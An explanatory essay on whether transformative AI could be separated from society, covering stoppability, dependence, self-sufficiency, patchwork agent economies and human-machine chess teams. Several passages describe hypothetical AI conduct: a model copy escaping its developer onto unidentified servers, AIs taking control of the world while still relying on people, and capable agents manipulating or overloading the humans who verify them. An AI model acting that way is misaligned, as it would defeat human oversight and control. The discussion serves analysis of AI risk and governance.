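# Hybrid human-machine systems and whether transformative AI could be separated from society

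## What does it mean for AI to be separable from the society around it?

A hybrid human-machine system is an arrangement in which people and artificial intelligence (AI) each do part of the thinking or deciding. A small example is a bank where software scores each loan application and an employee approves or refuses it. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI instead describes a distinct machine that its makers could confine, monitor or unplug. Other writers expect powerful AI to exist only as part of networks of people, firms, software and infrastructure, and so doubt that there will be a separate thing to unplug. The disagreement is partly about how technology and institutions will develop and partly about what "separate" means. The word covers at least four properties, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

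The AI in dispute is usually transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offered the comparison with the two revolutions as a rough definition and then added a more detailed one. Any of three things would satisfy the detailed version:

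- AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition
- AI that can do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or earned over half its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is itself the main driver of the transition

Karnofsky's definition is looser than those of artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can) or superintelligence (an intellect far beyond people's in nearly every field). It allows for an AI that beats people in a few important fields but lacks many ordinary human abilities. It is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be, and in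 *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

The rough definition identifies AI by its effects, which could come from a machine alone or from a machine together with the laboratories, firms and ministries that use it. The detailed definition is closer to describing a machine alone, since its first two descriptions require the AI to do the work unaided. But Karnofsky added that human scientists working with such an AI might make faster progress than the AI alone.

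A socio-technical system consists of people, rules, organisations and machines that produce a result only by working together. Eric Trist, Ken Bamforth and Fred Emery of the Tavistock Institute in London coined the term around the Second World War, based on their work with English coal miners. At an airport, for example, the aircraft, the controllers and the rules on spacing cannot move passengers without one another. *Human-Machine Networks* (2016) similarly defines human-machine networks as able to reach goals that would not be feasible without interaction between their human and machine members. A hybrid human-machine system is a socio-technical system in which machines do some of the thinking, not just the lifting or calculating. Researchers who try to design such systems well use the term "hybrid intelligence", which *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes as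 combining human and artificial capabilities to achieve complex goals. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) applies the idea to society at large, assuming that people and machines already form a single social system.

Even with a bank's credit-scoring program, it is hard to say where the AI ends. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described an AI system as having sensors, an "operational logic" and actuators, the parts that carry a decision out. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) applied this description to credit scoring in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. On a strict reading, the scoring program is not an AI system because it has no actuator. It becomes one only if the bank employee who grants the loan counts as a component, as the OECD's diagram allowed.

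### From a file to an organisation

In everyday speech, "the AI" can refer to any of four layers. The bottom layer is the model, which Sun and colleagues define as trained parameters and their architecture. The parameters are the numbers that training produces, and the architecture specifies how to compute with them. In practice, the model is one or more files. It does nothing until someone loads it onto a computer, and anyone who has it can copy it.

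A running service is one or more copies of the model, loaded on servers and answering requests. Large models usually run on specialised chips in data centres, large collections of networked servers. People reach them over the internet, through a web page or an interface that lets other programs call the model, so the user's own building may contain no part of the AI. However, if a model has open weights, meaning that its developer has made the parameters public, anyone with suitable hardware can run their own copy.

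The product is the service together with the things that make it useful, such as a screen to type into, standing instructions, filters, a database to consult, and permission to send messages or move money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts GPT-5, which is a model, with ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Under the EU AI Act, too, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. The tools and permissions matter because a model alone cannot act. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a game-playing model produces probabilities for possible moves, and other software makes the move.

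The product sits within the organisation that uses it, alongside staff, procedures, contracts and older software. The organisation turns the product's scores into decisions, such as refusing a loan.

An order aimed at one layer can leave the others unchanged. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI, its developer, added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the restrictions applied to the service, while the data may have remained in the model. Similarly, a firm that cancels its subscription removes the AI from the firm, but the service continues for everyone else.

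### Four questions in one word

An AI is self-contained if its abilities lie in the machine itself rather than in the network of people and tools around it. One way to test this is to imagine copying the model onto a new computer in an empty room, with electricity but no internet connection, company database or staff to correct its mistakes. Anything it can still do there, it can do by itself. A model that writes sonnets would still write them, but a shop's recommendation model would do badly, because what customers see also depends on software that collects live data about them and applies business rules such as paid promotions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that access to a database or an outside service can change what a deployed AI achieves without changing its parameters.

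An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute complicates the example of the sonnets. It describes language models as a way of relating their users to the people who wrote the training text, so that someone who seems to be talking to a machine is also dealing with "an assemblage of people". If that is right, no language model is self-contained in its origins. It might still be self-contained in operation, just as a person educated by others can work alone, and the empty room tests only operation.

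An AI is stoppable when someone has both the technical means and the authority to switch it off, and neither is enough alone. For example, an engineer with the password may have no right to use it, and a minister with that right may not know where the copies are running. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the simple argument for switching off a dangerous AI assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They accept that these conditions often hold. The last condition mostly concerns what happens after the AI is switched off rather than whether the switch works, so it should be treated as a separate question.

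An AI is separable from the society around it if it is dispensable, meaning that society can do without it and the losses would be bearable. This depends largely on the fallback, which is another way for people or other software to do the work if the AI is withdrawn. The fallback can change even if the AI does not. If the last employees who knew the old procedure retire, an AI that was dispensable may no longer be. Whether losses are bearable is a judgement, and it has to specify for how long and for whom. A bank may easily withstand a one-hour outage that would ruin it if it lasted a month, and its customers may judge the hour differently.

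Lastly, an AI is self-sufficient if it could keep itself running, powered and repaired without human work. Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has proposed a stricter milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep growing, such a population would need to do more than repair power lines. It would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to hold them. Cotra stresses that ability is not enough, because AIs that could maintain a power station might still fail if people had never handed the power stations over to them. In a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra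 also raises an intermediate case, an AI population that still needs some people for unskilled physical work and directs them through cameras and earpieces.

Almost any combination of answers to these questions is possible. If a firm cancels a chatbot that drafts office e-mails, its staff can write their own, so the chatbot is both stoppable and dispensable. A payment company's fraud model, which checks every card transaction as it happens, may be just as easy to switch off, but a company with no fallback must then either let thefts through or hold up honest payments. In that case the model is stoppable but not dispensable. If a copy of a model escapes its developer's control and runs on servers that nobody has managed to identify, no one can stop it for the moment. It is still dispensable, because nobody relies on it, but it is not self-sufficient, because it needs electricity and hardware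 that people maintain.

The escaped copy also shows that people can't necessarily shut down an AI that needs them, since the technicians who keep its servers running may not know it is there. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world and hold it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Kings likewise ruled while depending on farmers. Conversely, a self-sufficient AI could still be stopped if someone kept both the right and the means to cut its power.

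### One hospital group, four answers

Imagine a group of a dozen hospitals that buys one AI service from an outside developer to handle triage, patient records and staffing. The software ranks arriving patients by urgency, writes and retrieves their notes, and draws up the staff rota. Nurses can overrule the ranking, and a manager signs the rota. The model is a file the developer owns, and the service runs in a data centre abroad. The product is what appears on the ward's screens, along with the software's permission to read charts and message staff. The AI is embedded, meaning the hospitals have built it into their daily work and other processes rely on it. For example, the pharmacy orders drugs based on the AI's notes.

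An AI model used in a hospital is only partly self-contained. Alone in an empty room, it could still rank a written list of symptoms, but it could not run an emergency department. That also takes a nurse to measure blood pressure, a record of last year's operation, and a doctor to act on the ranking. The ability to get the right patient into the right bed belongs to the hospital as a whole.

More than one party can stop the product. The group's directors can withdraw its permissions in their own hospitals, but they can't stop the service for other customers. The developer can shut the service down for everyone. If the model had open weights and the group ran a copy on its own servers, the directors could shut that copy down but the developer could not.

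Whether the group can do without the AI depends on what other ways of working it has kept. If nurses practise triage by hand twice a year and a second system holds a readable copy of the records, losing the AI would disrupt the group's work for about a week. Without those preparations, doctors would be treating patients whose allergies they could not look up. The directors could still switch the AI off, but they would hardly ever be willing to. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The AI may also be easier to replace for some tasks than for others. A manager with a spreadsheet could rebuild the rota in a day, but nobody could rebuild the records that way.

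The service is not self-sufficient, since it needs technicians, a power grid and new chips, all of which depend on human work. But this gives the hospitals no leverage, because the people it needs work for other companies in another country. The software would keep ranking patients even if the nurses walked out and nobody was treating them.

### Talking past one another

"Just unplug it" is a claim about whether people can stop an AI system, "we could not live without it" is about whether they can do without it, and "it needs us" is about whether it can keep running without them. All three are true of the hospital group without a fallback, so people who trade these slogans may not actually disagree. An argument goes wrong when it treats evidence for one property as evidence for another. AI's need for human engineers doesn't show that people could always stop it, because those engineers may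 not know what they are maintaining or may lack the authority to shut it down. Similarly, the fact that a shutdown would cause misery doesn't mean that no off switch exists.

Much of the wider dispute depends on whether AI is self-contained. People who fear an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research, tend to picture abilities growing inside one laboratory regardless of what the rest of society does. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay starts from the opposite view, treating the idea that large models are developing into self-motivated agents as a category error. It compares the models instead with markets and bureaucracies, which also process information on a scale no individual could manage, and which nobody would think of copying onto an isolated computer.

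## Why do some researchers expect advanced AI to stay part of human institutions?

The idea that people and machines form one system is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a treatise called "The Book of the Machines" persuaded a country long ago to destroy its advanced machinery. It argues that machines are evolving far faster than animals or plants and could become people's masters. It answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce without human help by noting that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system.

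Butler's imaginary author also argues that humanity would die out in six weeks if people lost every tool, down to knives and clothes, along with the knowledge of how to make more. The author therefore recommends destroying only the machines that people can spare, before they become more dependent. A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies, so that a man digging with a spade has a longer forearm. The Erewhonians follow the first writer and destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. The second writer denies that machines are separate from people at all, while the first treats them as separate things that people have come to need.

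### From symbiosis to superintelligence

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider also took pollination as a model, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). A fig tree depends on one species of wasp to pollinate it, and the wasp's larvae live and feed inside the fig, so each needs the other. Licklider hoped to couple people and computers as tightly. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. To see how much routine work there was, he tracked the hours he spent on technical thinking in 1957. He spent about 85% of that time getting into a position to think, for instance by finding information or plotting graphs. In one case, he did several hours of calculation to set up a comparison of six experiments that he then understood in a few seconds.

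Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two arrangements that resemble it. In "mechanically extended man", a person supplies all the initiative and the machine extends the person's arm or eye. In "humanly extended machines", engineers try to automate everything, and people do whatever proves too hard to automate. Licklider expected that in a true symbiosis, the contributions of people and equipment would often blend so completely that they would be hard to separate in analysis. This is close to the modern claim that there will be no separately identifiable AI.

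But Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He thought machines would probably outdo the human brain at most things eventually, and that symbiosis would fill "a fairly long interim" before then. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis, which left about 15 years to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

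Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, is usually placed on the other side of the argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay blames Vinge's work of the 1990s for the popular picture of a machine that quickly evolves from human-level intelligence into something with its own goals. Yet Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and people take part in three of them:

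- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvements to the human intellect

Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "Intelligence Amplification" and thought it was very likely a much easier route to the singularity than AI alone, because in people, evolution has already solved the hardest problems. In 1993, Vinge wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also wrote that the internet, used as a combined human and machine tool, was advancing fastest of all and might reach the singularity first.

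Vinge had also hoped that these routes would be clearly safer, but admitted he could not be sure they were. Amplifying a few individuals could create a "rather sinister elite". People have inherited a deadly attitude to competition, so Vinge thought that a creature designed from scratch might be more benign than one built on a human core. Even if people remain part of the most capable system, the rest of humanity may not be safe from it.

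The network route gained its own research centre in 2012, when researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel founded the Global Brain Institute to work on a mathematical theory of how information spreads across the internet in a brain-like way. Its best-known theorist, Francis Heylighen, accepts that technology will drive an explosion in intelligence. In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013), he argues that this intelligence will be spread across all people and artefacts connected through the internet, rather than contained in a single AI system. Veitas and Weinbaum (2015), in *Cognitive Development of the Web*, describe a still broader "sociotechnological system" that includes individuals, technology, institutions, worldviews, culture and the whole biosphere.

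A definition this broad makes the claim hard to dispute but not very informative. An AI that ran on rented servers and used the internet to trick people into working for it would belong to the global brain just as much as a public library does. The definition leaves open whether the AI would need those people or could replace them next year.

A global brain could still include a distinct machine. In *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013), an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that an artificial general intelligence could act as the network's "central conscious theater". In his proposal, the network's thought would become more unified and goal-directed, and the machine would become more intelligent by drawing on the content, software and people online. The AI would be embedded in the network but still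 identifiable, and in principle someone could remove it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted human networks as a possible route to superintelligence but argued that machines would probably overtake them. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* diagrams the book's five routes: AI, whole brain emulation (copying a brain into software), biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and "networks and organizations", which would link human minds with one another and with software. The last route, if it succeeded, would produce a collective superintelligence. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom uses this term for a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

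Bostrom did not dismiss the network route. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on the book, lists the gains in collective intelligence that he credited to language, writing, printing, larger populations and better organisation. But he thought machines had physical advantages that no reorganisation of people could match. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while processors run billions of steps in that time. Engineers can also copy a program onto as many computers as they can afford, edit it, and let the copies share what they learn, none of which people can do with brains. Better networks would still matter, mainly because a better-organised humanity would build AI sooner, and the diagram has arrows from networks to AI and to brain emulation.

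Those advantages concern what machines could do once they exist. Owners, voters or regulators might still not let machines do it without people, and much of the modern case for embedding rests on such institutions. Goertzel (2015) is drawn to both sides. In *Superintelligence*, an article named after Bostrom's book, Goertzel prefers Weinbaum and Veitas's account of intelligence, in which it develops in close contact with a changing environment, to Bostrom's model of a machine maximising a reward. Yet Goertzel agrees with Bostrom that superhuman AI would differ from people far more than a genius differs from a fool, and expects AI to transform the world well within 16 years of reaching human level.

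### The argument that intelligence is social

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), members of a Google research team, make the boldest recent case that advanced AI will stay part of human institutions. They call the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They start from the premise that human intelligence is already a property of groups, and claim that each earlier "intelligence explosion" produced a larger social unit and left the individual brain much as it was. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of that knowledge into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how the accounts served the economy,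 so the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe.

Developers train language models on the written record of this social thinking, and Evans and colleagues argue that the models also reason socially. They conclude that more powerful AI will come from richer social systems, and that these systems will be hybrid. They call the members "centaurs", composites of people and machines. For example, one person might direct many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), or one AI might serve many people.

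The claim that models reason socially comes from an experiment in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, a 2026 paper by Evans and Agüera y Arcas with Junsol Kim and others. The researchers studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In these steps they found passages that read like several people questioning, checking and reconciling one another's views. They then primed and amplified this conversational style, and concluded that it is one cause of the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Base models also began to produce more of this back-and-forth when developers rewarded them only for correct answers.

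This is decent evidence that disagreement improves reasoning, but it counts against the idea that AI will need human partners. A mathematician shows a proof to colleagues because they may notice a mistake she missed. If a model can generate the colleague's objections as well as the proof, there is less need for the colleague. Such a model would continue the debate even in the empty room of the earlier thought experiment. The model must have learned its arguments and objections from human writing, but the reward for correct answers suggests that some of its later improvement did not depend on imitating more human conversation.

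The historical premise has a similar gap. Evans and colleagues may be right that every earlier jump in intelligence was social, but only animals and people were available to form those earlier societies. The record is therefore equally consistent with the next jump coming from a society of people and AI systems or from a society of AI systems alone. Some of the paper's examples fit the second prediction better, such as agents that copy themselves, assign subtasks to the copies and recombine the results, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Evans and colleagues also expect most of the minds involved to be non-biological. Bostrom accepted a similar history of language, writing and institutions but still expected machines to take over from human networks.

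Evans and colleagues compare these jumps with the major transitions in evolution, such as the move from single cells to animals. The comparison is not very reassuring about the position of people, because in many of those transitions, units that once reproduced on their own could later do so only as part of a larger whole. A liver cell is embedded in the body but has no control over what the body does. The scribe likewise belonged to the grain system without understanding it or being able to change its course.

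Some researchers state that "humans remain in the loop". Their main support for this is a principle from the founders of the United States, that no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. They want governments to run AI systems that audit those of companies and of other branches of government, with conflict and oversight built into the arrangement. This is a sensible reason to keep people involved, but it isn't evidence that companies and governments will do so if leaving people out is cheaper.

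The argument establishes that AI depends on people only if people supply something that AI systems cannot get from one another. This could be unwritten knowledge or judgement about what people want. Licklider expected people to set the goals, "at least in the early years". The AI researcher Hugo de Garis has objected that the human share of any human-machine combination would become negligible as the machine share grew, and studies of human-AI teams offer evidence on whether that is already happening. Legal authority may be the strongest candidate, because only a person or an organisation can currently own a company or sign a contract, no matter how capable an AI system is. But legislatures can change the law, and this form of dependence has little to do with whether intelligence is social.

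Evans, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and Cosma Shalizi make a more modest version of the social argument. They argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, comparable to print, markets and bureaucracies. Farrell, a political scientist, develops the social part of this claim in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter, using the work of Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher. Simon argued that people can process only a little information, so they rely on outside arrangements to process it for them. For example, someone buying bread can act on its price without knowing anything about the wheat harvest.

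The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls such simplified representations "coarse-grainings". A price is a coarse-graining of supply and demand conditions, and a census is one of a population. A language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text, and people can use the model through ordinary language. Any simplification loses detail, so it matters how the model's simplifications interact with those that firms and ministries already use. For example, a welfare office sorts people into legal categories, and a model trained for good average performance may do worst on the same small groups that those categories fit badly.

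This is persuasive as an account of how people use AI, but less so as a forecast that AI will remain inside human institutions, because models depend less on people than markets do. Shalizi, quoted by Farrell, describes markets and bureaucracies as systems that human minds and bodies "instantiate". If all the traders go home, there is no market, but a language model can still run after its users leave and, with the right permissions, keep working on whatever task they left it. The comparison holds as long as models mainly connect people with what other people have written, and weakens as models take on long tasks of their own. The Knight essay also concedes that its focus on language models downplays uses such as predicting the shapes of proteins, where the comparison with a bureaucracy is less natural.

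E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, holds that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Weyl told a Harvard audience in November 2025 that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have capabilities that individuals lack. One example was Kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement. Factories gave line workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which made them better at improving their own step.

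Weyl uses a lower threshold for superintelligence than Bostrom does. A car company is superintelligent by the standard of a single person, since no one person could design and build a modern car. Bostrom's standard is every cognitive system that now exists, including the car company. So Weyl's examples can't show that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense already exists, or that it will include people when it arrives. Weyl also warned against engineering systems to be separate from people. Such systems, Weyl argued, become dangerous because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable, and useless because they play no part in production. But if separated systems were useless, few firms would pay for them and the danger would be small. The warning makes most sense if separation is possible and sometimes profitable, which is what the critics of embedding believe.

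### The argument from slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say less about the nature of intelligence and more about how organisations take up new tools. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) became the standard alternative to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies use AI to speed up AI research and lose control of the result within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor's case can be laid out in three premises:

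1. A technology changes society when people use it, which may be long after someone invents it.
2. Using a powerful technology well means reorganising work around it, and that is slow.
3. The main obstacles lie outside the technology, so a better technical design does not remove them.

If all three are true, AI will change society about as fast as institutions can adapt. People would have time to notice and correct problems, and they would be making the decisions along the way.

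A good deal of history supports the second premise. Electricity and computers both took a long time to deliver their benefits. Farrell, drawing on Narayanan and Kapoor's work, reports that air traffic control still relies in many respects on mid-twentieth-century technology because rebuilding a working system around something new is so hard. In a later guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor applied the third premise to AI research itself. They do not expect AI that improves its own design to lead to superintelligence, because improved design cannot overcome the outside bottlenecks "to building and deploying powerful AI systems". They also doubt that a very intelligent system would gain much by predicting and manipulating people. They argue that extra computation brings only small gains in forecasting, unlike in chess, and that trained teams of human forecasters with simple tools can already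 achieve nearly all the accuracy possible.

The argument depends mainly on the premise about outside obstacles, which seems only partly right. Some of the delay in adopting a technology comes from the work of connecting new software to old databases, rewriting procedures and training staff. A sufficiently capable AI could do much of this work and so shorten the delay. A new firm can also skip the conversion, since it has no old procedures to convert. Other delays would remain. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take five years, and a town could still refuse a data centre even if the application were well written.

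Farrell offers a stronger reason to expect slow adoption, which is that adoption is political. Putting a major technology to use often means changing who does what and who is paid for it, and people fight over that. If nurses and hospital managers disagree about whether software should set staffing levels, a better model does not resolve their conflict of interest, and might even sharpen it by raising the stakes. However, research inside a company developing AI largely escapes both kinds of delay, because the company can use its newest model there without waiting for hospitals or airports to adopt anything. For slow adoption to keep AI in step with society, progress inside that company would also have to depend on things outside it, such as experiments that take time or chips that other firms make.

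Some critics thought the word "normal" was complacent. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the guide that their message is not "nothing to see here". They expect AI to have large social effects that nobody can deduce from the technology, as cars and social media did, so they advise making society resilient to many kinds of shock. Farrell complains that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about what those effects will be.

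Those who expect AI to be adopted slowly generally also expect it to stay within human institutions. But slow adoption would leave the old ways of working in place for longer, so for years society could give AI up with tolerable disruption. In the hospital group, for example, most nurses would still remember how to do triage without the software. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to think that people will keep control of AI for some time, but not that AI will be inseparable from society.

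### The argument that general ability will be a patchwork

The third argument is about which AI systems the economy will reward. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, observes that most safety research assumes one very capable system built by one institution. The paper suggests that artificial general intelligence could instead first appear as a "patchwork", a group of agents that can together do what none of them can do alone. Eric Drexler had earlier proposed that superhuman capability would come from many narrow AI services. In the patchwork scenario, the paper describes general intelligence as a "state of affairs" in a mature economy of agents, so there would be no single machine to identify as the AGI.

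They illustrate the idea with a financial report that none of four agents could have produced alone. Agent A receives the request and sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines everything into a summary.

Their first premise is that individual models have uneven abilities. A model may reason at the level of a PhD on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. They also point to models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. They put it at under three hours for most models on software tasks, but time horizons have since grown well past that. As single models manage longer jobs, fewer jobs need to be divided just because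 one agent cannot finish them.

The second premise is about cost and doesn't depend on models being weak. For most tasks, businesses don't need the best model available and choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised ones to be slightly cheaper still. That is plausible, but a buyer who uses several models also has to coordinate them. If Agent C misreads a filing, somebody has to find out which of the four agents made the mistake. A slightly more expensive model that does the whole report may be better value, just as a firm may hire a permanent employee to avoid negotiating with a dozen contractors.

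Agents must also be able to find one another, exchange information and pass on work. Companies have published shared standards for this, including the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that their spread could matter as much as improvements in the agents. Finally, firms must be able to deploy agents cheaply. If every deployment requires months of adjustment, the network stays sparse and general ability emerges late or not at all. If the cost of connecting agents falls to nearly nothing, the network could grow very fast, perhaps faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

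A patchwork of agents becomes generally intelligent only if the agents are easy to fit together. This condition conflicts with the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to remain manageable because it is hard to fit into existing organisations. Both arguments could be right about different parts of the economy, for example if agents traded freely with one another online while hospitals and courts adopted them slowly. But then general ability would arise in the part with the fewest people.

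Tomašev and colleagues say that the main human role in the mature agent economy will be "orchestration and verification", but their premises don't guarantee this. In their example the orchestrator is Agent A, and elsewhere they mention fully automated firms. They also describe a weaker, hybrid form of patchwork in which agents choose the objectives, coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs. Licklider would have called this a humanly extended machine, not a symbiosis. People would still be a necessary part of the system, but they would have almost no influence over its aims. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a highly capable system might manipulate the people verifying its work or send them more decisions than they could examine.

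A patchwork of many agents could still have a single owner. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents may all be copies of one base model, which they consider an advantage because copies are less likely to work against each other. One company could then run thousands of them in its own data centres, each with different instructions and tools. From outside, they would look much like the single powerful system that the patchwork was supposed to replace, and the company could switch them off. For the argument to support the idea that there is no separate system to unplug, the agents must belong to many firms and rely on services that none of those firms controls.

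If that happens, it may be hard to notice that general intelligence has arrived. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but a patchwork of agents can form without anyone releasing it as a whole. It might form gradually as agents acquire skills, or suddenly if someone introduces better software for dividing tasks among them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across many subjects, and for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

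They mainly propose keeping the agent economy separate by design. Agents would trade in a controlled market, with access to the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure only through monitored gateways, and automatic brakes could slow or pause activity. The researchers even think a market of agents could be easier to govern than one powerful AI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than the internal workings of a single model. But they acknowledge that separation is difficult because the agents are valuable for their effects on the real world. Each gateway that lets an agent pay a supplier or order medicine makes the market more useful but harder to close.

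## Do people remain a working part of the system as machines improve?

Hugo de Garis argued in 2005 that no mixture of people and machines could stay balanced for long. As Goertzel reports the argument, human brains use very little of the computing power their matter could in principle provide, so machines have far more room to improve. Any hybrid must therefore eventually either limit its machine part to keep it in some balance with the human part, or become an essentially non-human system in which people are a trivially small fraction. An example of the second outcome is a global brain whose computers do all but one quadrillionth of the thinking.

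Goertzel grants that de Garis has a point, but replies that people have not made ants or bacteria obsolete, so superhuman AI need not make people obsolete. Ants are a weak example because they live alongside human organisations without being part of any, and de Garis was asking whether people would remain part of the system, not whether they would survive. Gut bacteria are a better example. They break down fibre that the body cannot digest itself, so they are a working part of a person although they do none of the thinking.

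A part's share of the thinking is therefore a poor measure of what it contributes. Licklider took hours to plot his six experiments and seconds to understand them, but the plotting would have been pointless without those seconds. A better test is whether the result gets worse when the person leaves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess, sets out the comparison in symbols. If P(H) is how well a person performs alone, P(A) how well the AI does alone, and P(H+A) how well they do together, then:

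- augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)
- synergy = P(H+A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

Suppose a person scores 60 on some task, the machine scores 80, and the two together score 75. Augmentation is +15, so the person does better with the machine than without it. When the machine is the stronger partner, synergy is the amount the person adds to the machine's score. Here it is −5, so an employer who cares only about the score would do better to use the machine alone.

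### When people stopped helping at chess

Chess has an unusually long record of human-machine teams. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each player had a PC running chess software. As Kasparov recalled in a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. The software warned both players of tactical blunders, which removed Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

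In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, and Kasparov credited their skill at "coaching" the machines to look deeply into positions. In his account, their better process let them beat stronger players who also had machines.

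Even in those years, the size of the human advantage depended on the measure. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used Stockfish 4, a stronger chess program released in 2013, to reanalyse eight freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008. He compared 850 freestyle performances with about as many by computers alone. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice. They did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the average size of their errors, although the computers that did best on this measure also had more time to think.

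The human members of these teams usually decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed, according to the economist Tyler Cowen in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), and often contributed no chess judgement of their own. Engines then became so strong that this no longer helped. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine finished first and the best human-machine team came third. Choosing between engines became useful again when ones built on quite different principles appeared, but by then a program could make the choice. Zahavy and colleagues combined up to ten AI systems, starting with DeepMind's AlphaZero, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

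People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move and the rules allow engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, used to win by doing more research than his opponents. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) gives an example in which the engines of the time recommended castling because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn, but the defender could block the position and draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win.

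Engines based on neural networks closed most of these gaps within about two years. Edwards won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Strong correspondence tournaments now regularly end without a single win. This is slightly ambiguous evidence about the human role, because if perfect play leads to a draw, neither a person nor a machine can improve on it. But a player with a good engine can rarely gain anything by adding good ideas of their own.

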